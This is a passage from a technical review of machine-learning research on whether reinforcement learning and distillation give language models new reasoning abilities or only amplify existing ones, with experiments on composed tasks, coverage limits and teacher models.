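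The argument depends on small samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods push the model in the same direction, because raising the probability of whatever successful answers contain lowers the probability of everything else. The methods differ in real training because it uses small groups and repeatedly copies the few answers that happened to succeed.

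A similar effect may have hurt rejection fine-tuning on the string functions. If a string has no vowels, a model that skips the step that removes them still gets the right answer, and rejection fine-tuning then trains the model to repeat the omission. On other problems, skipping the step leads to wrong answers, but only reinforcement learning trains on those answers.

Supervised training on composed tasks also tends to generalise poorly. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models trained directly on questions that required combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt scored 90 per cent on familiar facts and reasoning paths, but only 18 per cent on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap in models that had first mastered reasoning with each kind of fact separately.

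### Simplifying circuits

In the grammar, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the small model could have memorised a list of useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model. The task was to simplify circuits of logic gates. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The output of B ⊕ B is always 0, and A ⊕ 0 is just A, so A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) can be reduced to A in two steps, or in one with a shortcut.

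They replaced the gate names with invented symbols and used fine-tuning to teach the model what the symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that were one step too long, 20 of 40 that were two steps too long, 6 of 40 at three steps and 4 of 40 at four. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

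The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised string. The table lists four shortcuts that fine-tuning had not demonstrated. X and Y stand for any part of a circuit, ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT.

| Shortcut | Needed in GRPO training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
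| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model used the third shortcut even though it had never needed it in training. Like the first two, this shortcut relies on finding a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it. The fourth is a standard textbook rule that Qwen had very probably seen in pretraining, so this result counts against the idea that GRPO only elicited Boolean algebra Qwen had already learned. It is only weak evidence, because there were just 20 test cases for the last two shortcuts.

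### Chaining mathematics problems

These tasks are all artificial. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by making the second of two problems depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second asks for the simplified form of an expression that contains the number 1. The chained version calls the first answer X and replaces the 1 with Y, where Y is 6 less than X. The answer to the second problem stays the same, but the model now has to solve the first problem to reach it.

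Xu and colleagues wanted to get more use out of easy problems, because GRPO provides no training signal on problems that a model solves on every attempt. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems in the usual way, the share of such problems passed half within 50 steps and levelled off at about three-quarters. Training on 12,000 chained problems instead raised the average score on six benchmarks from 28.1 to 30.3 per cent. On chains of three problems, the 4B model scored 69 per cent after training on chains of two, compared with 40 per cent after training on the original problems. The 14B model scored 80 per cent, compared with 70.

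Two controls help explain the gain. Pairing the same problems without linking them lowered the benchmark average to 24.8 per cent, so longer prompts alone do not help. Chaining the problems but giving the model the first answer yielded 28.0 per cent, about the same as ordinary training. The model evidently has to find the intermediate value itself. Doing so may teach it to carry a result forward, or the chained problems may simply be hard enough that the model again produces both right and wrong answers.

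The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved most, from 25 to 48 per cent on AIME24. But after ordinary training it had scored lower than the 14B model, so part of this gain may reflect a poor baseline. All of these scores are averages over single attempts. They show that practice at composition helps with real mathematics, but not that the models solved problems their starting versions could never have solved.

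### Practising whole tasks or single skills

Yuan's result suggests that practice on single functions does little for composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely and in both directions. Its tasks involve standard ways of organising data in a program. In a single-skill problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem continues with more operations, such as deleting the first item and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

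Training on single operations improved the models' performance on them but helped little or not at all with composed problems. Training on composed problems improved performance on those problems and largely kept or improved performance on single operations. The pattern held for models from three families. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result. Its researchers left a third of the atomic skills out of reinforcement learning, then tested two ways of putting them back. Adding them as isolated exercises did little for longer combinations, but adding them inside composed examples restored much of the lost performance.

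He et al. trained every model for the same number of steps. A composed problem contains several operations, so the models trained on composed problems also got more practice at each operation. This extra practice can't explain the most extreme case, where models had to work through several branches of a calculation and then merge the results. All the models were nearly perfect on the single operations, but the one trained only on those operations fell to almost zero on larger composed problems.

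Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate over a long task. The other part is that composed tasks produce situations that single-skill practice rarely covers. Imagine a model that always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 per cent of its single-skill problems. It will score 99 per cent on those. If the same situation comes up at a fifth of the steps in a composed task, the model will fail 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, of ten-step tasks. He and colleagues express this as a bound:

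P(failure on the composed task) ≤ C · ε

ε is the error rate on single-skill problems. C measures how much more often a situation can arise over a whole composed task than in single-skill practice, and is at least the number of steps. In the example, ε is 0.01 and C is 10 × 0.2/0.01, or 200, so the bound is 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so in this case a high single-skill score doesn't guarantee anything about performance on the composed task.

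The first step of a composed task is a single-skill problem, so no errors from earlier steps can affect it. A mistake on that step usually spoils the final answer, so a model that gets 90 per cent of composed tasks right must get at least about 90 per cent of first steps right.

### Whether combining old parts is still selection

A supporter of the selection account can accept all of this and still argue that a combination of old parts contains nothing new, and that training selected individual steps instead of whole answers.

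This reply works well for the string functions. Once a model has written down that func_2 turns htoek into htk, finding func_14 of htk is a single-function problem, which it can usually solve. The starting model mainly failed by stopping too early or applying functions in the wrong order. It already continued now and then, and training made it more likely to continue correctly.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that a model can perform every operation in a procedure and still be unable to combine them. They trained a small transformer on chains of one and two string operations. When they tried reinforcement learning on chains of five, the model never produced a correct answer and so never earned a reward. Next they had the model perform one operation at a time, with a program passing each output to the next operation, and 77 per cent of the resulting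 answers were correct. If unreliable steps had been the only obstacle, the model should have solved many of the chains unaided, but it could not chain the operations by itself. After a short period of supervised training on the program-assisted answers, some of which were wrong, reinforcement learning made steady progress. The model had performed every operation in that training data, but the program had chained them together.

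A model may be able to perform a step without knowing when to use it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed every Countdown solution of the form A/B + C, and the longer forms built on it, from a model's training set. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other forms, it used the missing ones correctly. Although this can be called selection, because the model could already write the expressions, it had learned to recognise which puzzles needed them. The sampling results suggest that it could barely do so before.

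A broad mode, such as a careful persona, is also a weak explanation. If training on single functions had made the model more careful in general, its answers to nested functions should have improved too, but they hardly did. Supporters can reasonably reply that training on single functions never rewards the model for continuing to a second one, so it would not reinforce that habit. But they are then describing the specific habit of passing one result to the next operation, rather than general carefulness, and they have to show that the starting model already had it.

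The grammar experiment is the hardest case to explain as selection among existing steps, because the shortcuts are themselves new steps. In pretraining, the model had seen nd contract to q and qs contract to a, but not nds contract to a in one move. For this to be selection, the pretrained model would have to write that shortcut reasonably often when it had the chance. Abdulsalam and colleagues did not measure how often it did. The few solutions it found at the second and third levels suggest that it sometimes skipped steps, validly or otherwise, so reinforcement learning may have had some shortcuts to reinforce.

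The shortcuts depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data contained fewer contractions, shortcuts appeared later or did not appear reliably. In one version, Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the overall share of contractions but spread them out, so that one contraction followed another less often, and the model again failed to develop many shortcuts. The model needed pretraining examples of several contractions in a row, which reinforcement learning could then compress into a single step.

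One could still defend selection by moving down another level, from steps to tokens, but then the account would again fit any possible result.

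## What the starting model must already contain

The shortcuts in the grammar experiment depended on what the model had seen in pretraining, even though the pretrained model had never solved the hardest problems. If post-training can succeed on tasks the starting model never completes, its limits must depend on something other than whether that model can already complete the task. Mastery of the individual parts of a solution is the obvious candidate, but is not enough for post-training to succeed.

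### Complete solutions and their parts

Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is how often the model writes a complete correct answer, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable k. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each operation in a solution when the experimenter names the operation and supplies its input. If the model performs the m operations correctly with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, its primitive coverage is

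c(x) = min(q₁, …, qₘ)

The score is the minimum success rate across operations because one unreliable operation can block the whole solution. A model that performs nine operations perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only 5 per cent of the time scores 0.05, although its average success rate is above 0.9.

These measures sort tasks into three regimes. If both are high, the task is in the amplification regime. Reinforcement learning then makes existing solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises a lot and pass@k at large k rises little, as Yue and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. If the model has mastered the parts but almost never writes a complete solution, the task is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning can then work only if the model happens to produce enough complete solutions to earn rewards. If the model hasn't mastered the parts either, the task is acquisition-limited, and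 Qu recommends teaching the parts first. A model may also solve a task while failing the tests of its parts. Qu takes this as a sign that the tests are wrong or that the model solves the task another way.

The boundaries depend on the training budget as well as the model. Finding a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts requires a budget large enough to sample millions of answers.

### Perfect parts and no reward

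Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 58214 gives 82145, and applying G to that gives 12145. Each problem had two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate string. Three small models received different amounts of supervised training, followed by the same GRPO training from three random seeds.

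In each pair of numbers below, the first is the percentage of 150 test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. The second is its percentage accuracy on a single attempt afterwards.

| Supervised training | Accuracy on G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed problems | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
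| F, then 300 mixed problems | 0–1 | 3.3 → 17.2 | 2.0 → 23.4 | 9.3 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 100 | 18.0 → 45.2 | 63.3 → 97.9 | 7.3 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 100 | 89.3 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 98.9 | 53.3 → 86.8 |

In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G perfectly before reinforcement learning, but none solved a mixed problem in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero, but Gemma reached 47.6 per cent. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before training began. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start. Qu gives no matching counts for the two Qwen models, so this explanation rests on one case.

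The test problems were unlikely to reveal the difference in advance. If the starting model can sometimes solve only 6 of 2,000 prompts, a set of 150 will contain none of those 6 about 64 per cent of the time. Sampling many of the training problems is therefore a better way to predict whether reinforcement learning will work, because the rewards will come from those problems.

If every mode has a weight of at least 1 per cent, the selection account allows at most a hundredfold gain, which is too small to explain Gemma's. Gemma failed all 9,600 initial attempts, so its initial success rate was probably below 0.03 per cent, which would mean training multiplied it by at least 1,500. The Qwen results, however, are what we would expect if reinforcement learning needs something to amplify, even if it is rare.

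The third row fits poorly with Qu's second measure. These models failed almost every test of G alone, yet they sometimes used G correctly inside a complete solution, and reinforcement learning built on that. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 solved 9.3 per cent of the problems within 64 attempts in this condition, compared with 7.3 per cent when it had learned F, G and 100 mixed problems. The version that failed the tests of G also improved more during reinforcement learning. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

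Mastering both operations first did help at an earlier stage. The same 100 mixed examples did not help models that had learned only F, but they gave models that had learned both operations their first complete solutions. The mixed examples may still have taught a good deal, because only 22 sequences of two to four operations include both F and G. A set of 300 examples could easily have covered them all, in which case only the digits would have been new.

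### Practice at the edge of competence

A model's success rate on the problems it practises can matter more than its success rate on the problems it is eventually meant to solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, showed this with models whose pretraining they controlled completely. They pretrained 100-million-parameter transformers on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

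After pretraining, the model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. It almost never solved problems with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 group raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42 points. When training used problems with 17 to 20 operations instead, rewards stagnated. The model also learned little from problems in the pretraining range, and no training raised pass@128 on that range, where it was already close to 100 per cent.

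Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the two sides of the debate. Studies that found no gain at large k mostly tested tasks that pretraining had covered well, while those that found new abilities used tasks just beyond the model's reach. The explanation is sensible, but the experiment suits it unusually well because the longer problems consist of more of the same operations, so difficulty rises in small steps. Many real tasks don't get harder this gradually, so a model may have no problems just beyond its reach to practise on.

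The pretraining mixture also affected how much reinforcement learning could add. When a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the hardest part of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the 15-to-20 group by more than 22 points, the largest gain of any mixture tested. Models pretrained on more hard problems were better overall but gained less from reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, the pretraining data contained zoo problems of every length but only the simplest two-operation problems about schools. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining or less, the model failed to learn the longer ones. At 1 per cent, which is still about 100 million tokens, it learned even those with 20 operations. The amount needed depends on what the examples contain, since 0.1 per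 cent was enough for strong transfer when the school problems in pretraining covered every length.

### Methods that earned no reward

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, even when the model badly needed one. They used two types of arithmetic puzzle. In an evaluation problem, the model must apply a list of operations to a given number, and in an inversion problem, it must find the original number from the result. For example, adding 3 to a number and then doubling it gives 10. Backward reasoning means halving 10 and then subtracting 3. Forward reasoning means writing an equation in x and solving it, which becomes hard when there are many steps.

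The researchers fine-tuned some models on only the forward method or only the backward method, then trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems went from 10.7 to 11.0 per cent, and the backward-only model's accuracy on evaluation problems went from 11.9 to 11.6 per cent. A model fine-tuned on both methods rose from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent overall.

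Guessing probably accounts for most of the successes in the first two cases. The puzzles have only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning was therefore rewarding guesses, which can't teach a model to invert anything. Ordinary pass@k would be badly misleading here, because a model that can't do the task would still get at least one right answer in 64 random guesses 99.8 per cent of the time.

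The same researchers also chained several puzzles together, so that each answer fed into the next puzzle. Reinforcement learning improved the models on chains of three to five only when the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, although models trained without those chains could solve the separate puzzles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to compose string functions after practising them only one at a time.

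The two studies differ in the length of their practice problems. Yuan and colleagues used compositions of two functions, the shortest possible, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. If a model links two parts correctly 1 per cent of the time, and the links are independent, it earns a reward on one two-part chain in 100 but on only one five-part chain in 100 million. Adding two-part chains to the reinforcement learning data would test whether length explains the different results. Length can't be the full explanation, because Qu's practice problems included the shortest compositions and two of the three models still learned nothing.

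Training also failed to produce unfamiliar methods in *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) that shares several authors with DELTA. In one pair of tasks, the training problems ask how many five-letter words one can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which a model can work out by listing cases. The test problems ask how many words of length n one can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases is now impractical, but it is easy to count the impossible words and subtract them. Of the 3ⁿ words, only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

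Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each setting. The model improved on familiar problems, but its accuracy on problems that needed a new method often stayed at 0 per cent. In one setting, accuracy on these problems rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the simpler ones. In another, which involved the rank of matrices, training lowered it by 30 points from 70 per cent. Training on two skills separately raised accuracy on polygon rotation, for example, by almost 70 points from 13 per cent, but most tasks that combined two skills improved only slightly.

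These results are much weaker evidence of a limit than they look. The training problems never required the new method or the combined skill, so reinforcement learning gave no extra reward for either. The familiar method earned rewards throughout, which may explain why the model abandoned better approaches on the matrix problems. *OMEGA* therefore shows that training on an old strategy seldom produces a new one. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that training on single functions did little to improve performance on nested ones. In DELTA, by contrast, the model was trained on the kind of puzzle it was supposed to learn, and it eventually learned to solve it.

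### Why separate skills can still help

The best evidence that component skills matter comes from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, which studies how models combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a publication's new editor, and the model must recall who that editor's business partner is.

The researchers compared models that, before reinforcement learning, scored about the same on questions combining remembered facts with facts from the prompt. One model had learned to use each kind of fact separately, and the others had practised on a small share of the combined questions. After the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions, the first model's score nearly doubled, while the others barely improved. Models taught only one of the two skills did not generalise well either. The first model's advantage remained when the researchers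 matched the number of fine-tuning examples, so the amount of data does not explain it.

The advantage also persisted under repeated sampling. The model that had learned the skills separately still led its starting model at 512 attempts, while a model fine-tuned on combined questions had lost its lead by about 32. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning created something new. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves that selection among existing strategies can also raise pass@k at large k.

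Models that started with separate skills did better mainly on questions involving a relation absent from the training questions, where they averaged 48.8 per cent over three runs, against 31.5 per cent for models that started with combined questions. The two approaches scored about the same on new combinations of familiar relations.

Unlike Qu's Qwen models, the model with separate skills already answered 24 to 35 per cent of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of rewards to learn from. Good separate skills seem to make those rewards more useful, but they don't help a model that receives no rewards.

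### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning can narrow the kinds of reasoning a model produces. A model trained for many passes on forward reasoning may rarely produce any other kind, even if its pretraining covered backward reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model at several points during its pretraining.

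Researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. It also raised pass@32, at this checkpoint and at later ones. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning.

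Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing reported in other studies comes from the earlier fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their results also support a more modest reading, that the order of training changes which stage is credited with the gain. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes raised pass@32 above the base model's by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning appears to produce new solutions when it comes first, but only to select among existing ones when fine-tuning has already supplied them.

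In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a lead at 32 attempts could still disappear with more. Some random seeds failed at the earliest checkpoints, and the headline results use the successful ones. Two runs from the same checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but one improved substantially on the test while the other barely improved on single attempts and got worse on pass@32. Both started with the same coverage, so initial coverage alone can't have determined the outcome.

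On the harder MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning did less well than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics, to pretraining narrowed the gap. A model four times as large scored higher, but reinforcement learning was no more effective on it. Much as in the experiment with school problems, pretraining data mattered more than model size.

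Checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. That makes pass@k useful for choosing a checkpoint, although the same pattern would appear if every checkpoint gained the same amount.

### What a limit on coverage limits

Theorists have tried to explain why a model's rare successes matter so much. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. According to Qu, it shows that how well later procedures can recover those answers depends on coverage, not just on the prediction loss that pretraining minimises. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) connects the base model's coverage to the computation needed for efficient exploration. Both results concern how efficiently a method can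 find good answers.

A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that the model earns a reward only for a complete correct answer, that it practises only the problems of interest, and that it succeeds on them at an average rate of s. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then at most the sum of the chances for each attempt:

P(at least one reward) ≤ N · s

Until the first success, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the model needs at least 1/(2s) attempts for an even chance of one success. For a model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, that means at least 10,000 answers, which are easy to generate. For one that succeeds once in a trillion, it means at least 500 billion, and improving the update rule won't help because there are no differences in reward to learn from.

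This limit applies to the number of attempts needed to earn the first reward, and it depends on all of the assumptions. In the earlier example of twenty steps at even odds, the model needs about a million attempts to finish once. If a program checked each step and let the model retry it, the model would need only about 40 single-step attempts. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the feedback differs. Partial credit had a similar effect in DELTA, where the model had learned nothing from all-or-nothing rewards alone.

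The limit also stops applying once the first rewards arrive, because the updated model may succeed at a rate above s. A supporter of the selection account can fairly object that partial scores and worked solutions add outside information. Easier problems add much less, since the model still has to find every solution itself. A calculation based only on Zhang and colleagues' longest problems would have predicted failure on them, but practice on shorter ones was enough.

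## Distillation from a stronger model

A model that almost never earns a reward can still learn from a teacher's solutions, because they carry information from outside the model. This makes distillation the most obvious way for post-training to give a model something it lacked. However, much of the recent evidence suggests that students often learn little more from a teacher than how to choose better among outputs they could already produce.

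### What each form can transfer

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote. Training raises the student's logit for each of the teacher's tokens, and the gradient on that logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave the token. The gradient is therefore largest for tokens the student would almost never have written. This form can transfer nearly anything that fits in text, such as a fact, a theorem or a habit of checking one's work. But the student only practises continuing the teacher's text, so training never covers what to do after the student's own mistakes.

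A student can also learn to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. If the teacher would factor an expression 60 per cent of the time and expand it 35 per cent of the time, the student learns about both options from one example. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) cites experiments in which these probabilities passed on associations the teacher had memorised and the student had never directly seen.

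In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write the loss as

L = E[ Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ]

where pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token after the same partial answer, and the average is over answers the student writes. The student practises recovering from its own mistakes, and it gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end.

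However, this form has trouble teaching anything the student finds very improbable. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, give the push on the score of a token a as

push(a) = p(a) · (ℓ̄ − ℓ(a)), where ℓ(a) = log(p(a)/q(a))

and ℓ̄ is the average of ℓ over the student's own choices. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and a single wrong token takes the rest. Training on the teacher's answers pushes the right token's score up by about 0.9 on average, while on-policy distillation pushes it up by only 0.009. If the student's probability is one in a million, the first figure stays at 0.9 and the second falls to 0.000016. On-policy distillation thus shares a limitation with reinforcement learning, because both work mainly on what the student already writes.

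This may be why *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* reports that, on synthetic tasks, models learned new combinations of operations but not new facts. It also cites a contrary result, in which a model learned facts on-policy from a copy of itself that had extra information in its prompt.

### Wider coverage from teacher answers

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models derived from it: one trained by reinforcement learning, the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a version that DeepSeek distilled from its large reasoning model R1. The base model's pass@k caught up with that of the reinforcement learning version as k increased, but the distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that the distilled model had learned new reasoning patterns from R1.

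The comparison involves only one student, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 answers, so the amount of training may matter as much as the method. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with supervised training and once with a variant of GRPO. The table counts the problems gained and lost relative to the base model, with 256 answers per problem.

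| Benchmark | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | RL: gained | RL: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 97 | 46 | 45 | 110 |

On a sixth benchmark, AIME 2024, the base model and the supervised model each solved 19 of 30 problems, and the reinforcement learning model solved 20.

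Some of these changes must be due to chance, but chance would not make gains outnumber losses two to one under one method and the reverse under the other. With a single attempt, reinforcement learning scored higher than the supervised run, with 85.0 versus 78.2 per cent on MATH500 and 40.8 versus 36.0 per cent on Minerva. Wu and colleagues do not say where the answers for the supervised run came from, but the run was probably distillation, because *DeepMath-103K* (2025) supplies three R1 solutions for each problem.

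### Reasoning patterns and new knowledge

A teacher model's answers contain both a way of reasoning and specific mathematical knowledge. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They sampled 256 answers from the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for each of 7,500 training questions and dropped every question it never solved. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then answered the remaining questions, and they trained the student on up to four of the teacher's correct answers per question. Because the student had already solved each of these questions at least once, they reasoned that it would learn the teacher's reasoning patterns but no new knowledge.

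Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 per cent. But as the number of attempts grew, the base model overtook the trained one, much as it does after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size kept its lead. On AIME 2025 it reached 70.0 per cent at 256 attempts. The base model reached 56.7 per cent and solved no more problems with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation must bring new knowledge to widen the range of problems a student model can solve.

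The result fits the selection account, but the experiment changed several things at once. Kim and colleagues' student saw at most 30,000 answers, while DeepSeek's saw about 800,000, from a different teacher and on different questions. Nobody measured whether those answers contained knowledge that the student lacked; Kim and colleagues infer the answer from the size of the dataset. Even a solution to a familiar question can contain a theorem the student does not know. On AIME 2025, the gap between 70.0 and 56.7 per cent is only four problems.

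Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment without an outside teacher. They trained the same base model on its own correct answers, which raised test accuracy from 62.6 to only 63.4 per cent. Training it on answers from a version of itself that had been through reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.2 per cent, almost matching that version's 74.8. They take this to mean that reinforcement learning produced better answers than any the base model had given. A supporter of the selection account could reply that the base model's correct answers came from careless modes as well as careful ones, so copying them reinforced both.

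### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models learned its confident style but little of its accuracy. The training data was mostly finished chat replies. Since 2025, developers have usually trained student models on long worked solutions that include the teacher's intermediate steps, and the gains on hard mathematics have been large.

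Those gains don't necessarily mean that the teacher supplied new mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher to explain solutions given in its prompt. An explanation earned more reward if it made a student model more likely to write the correct solution, and less if it contained steps to which the student assigned low probability. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of these explanations, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 60.0 per cent (8 problems to 18).

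The teacher was trained from a model that scored 10 per cent on the same test. It was given the solutions, but 1,000 explanations from a much smaller model are unlikely to have contained most of the mathematics that the student later used. The reward also favoured steps that a student could nearly have written on its own. This is some of the best evidence that distillation can work by selection.

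The effect of adding data supports the same conclusion. The 32B student averaged 53.2 per cent on AIME 2024, MATH 500 and a set of graduate-level science questions before training, 71.4 after training on 1,000 explanations, and 73.2 after training on 17,000. About nine-tenths of the gain came from the first 1,000.

### Stronger teachers that teach nothing

Distillation does not simply copy ability, since a better teacher can produce a worse student. Li, Zuo and colleagues compared two teachers for a 1.5B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The second was a 7B model from DeepSeek's original distillation, and it scored slightly higher than the first. On-policy distillation from the first teacher closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between student and teacher, while distillation from the second produced no improvement.

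A reverse experiment used the reinforcement learning model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost all its gains. It fell to the same level with the 7B model as teacher, even though the 7B model outscored the student.

Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and must also offer what they call new knowledge. But *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning still helps when it can solve none of the training problems, and that a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student fails even when it solves them all. This suggests that the student does not mainly learn the solutions to those problems from the teacher.

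Hong and colleagues found that teachers trained with reinforcement learning concentrated their strongest corrections on the openings of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed. The larger teachers' strongest corrections fell more often on technical content, such as digits and recalled facts. The useful teachers seem to have taught the student how to manage a solution, which is close to what the selection account would predict.

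The token-level evidence also favours selection. Li, Zuo and colleagues restricted training to tokens that were among the 16 most probable for both student and teacher, and kept nearly the full benefit. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, left the student untrained and swapped in the teacher's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. With about 408 swaps per answer, a 1.7B student's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 74.5 per cent, close to the 4B teacher's 76.9. At about 63 per cent of the disagreements, the teacher's choice was already the student's second or third, so the student's main weakness was in selecting among tokens it already ranked highly. On-policy distillation corrected only some of this. After training, the student's top choice matched the teacher's at about 35 per cent of the places where they had differed.

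*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much of the gain from on-policy distillation came from problems the student had never solved beforehand. These problems made up between 23 and 60 per cent of the tests but accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. By contrast, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* cites the report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 on mathematics but reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint did not. Sixty-four attempts are too few to settle the matter, and the same paper also cites work in which the undistilled student caught up when given more attempts.

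### Preparing the student

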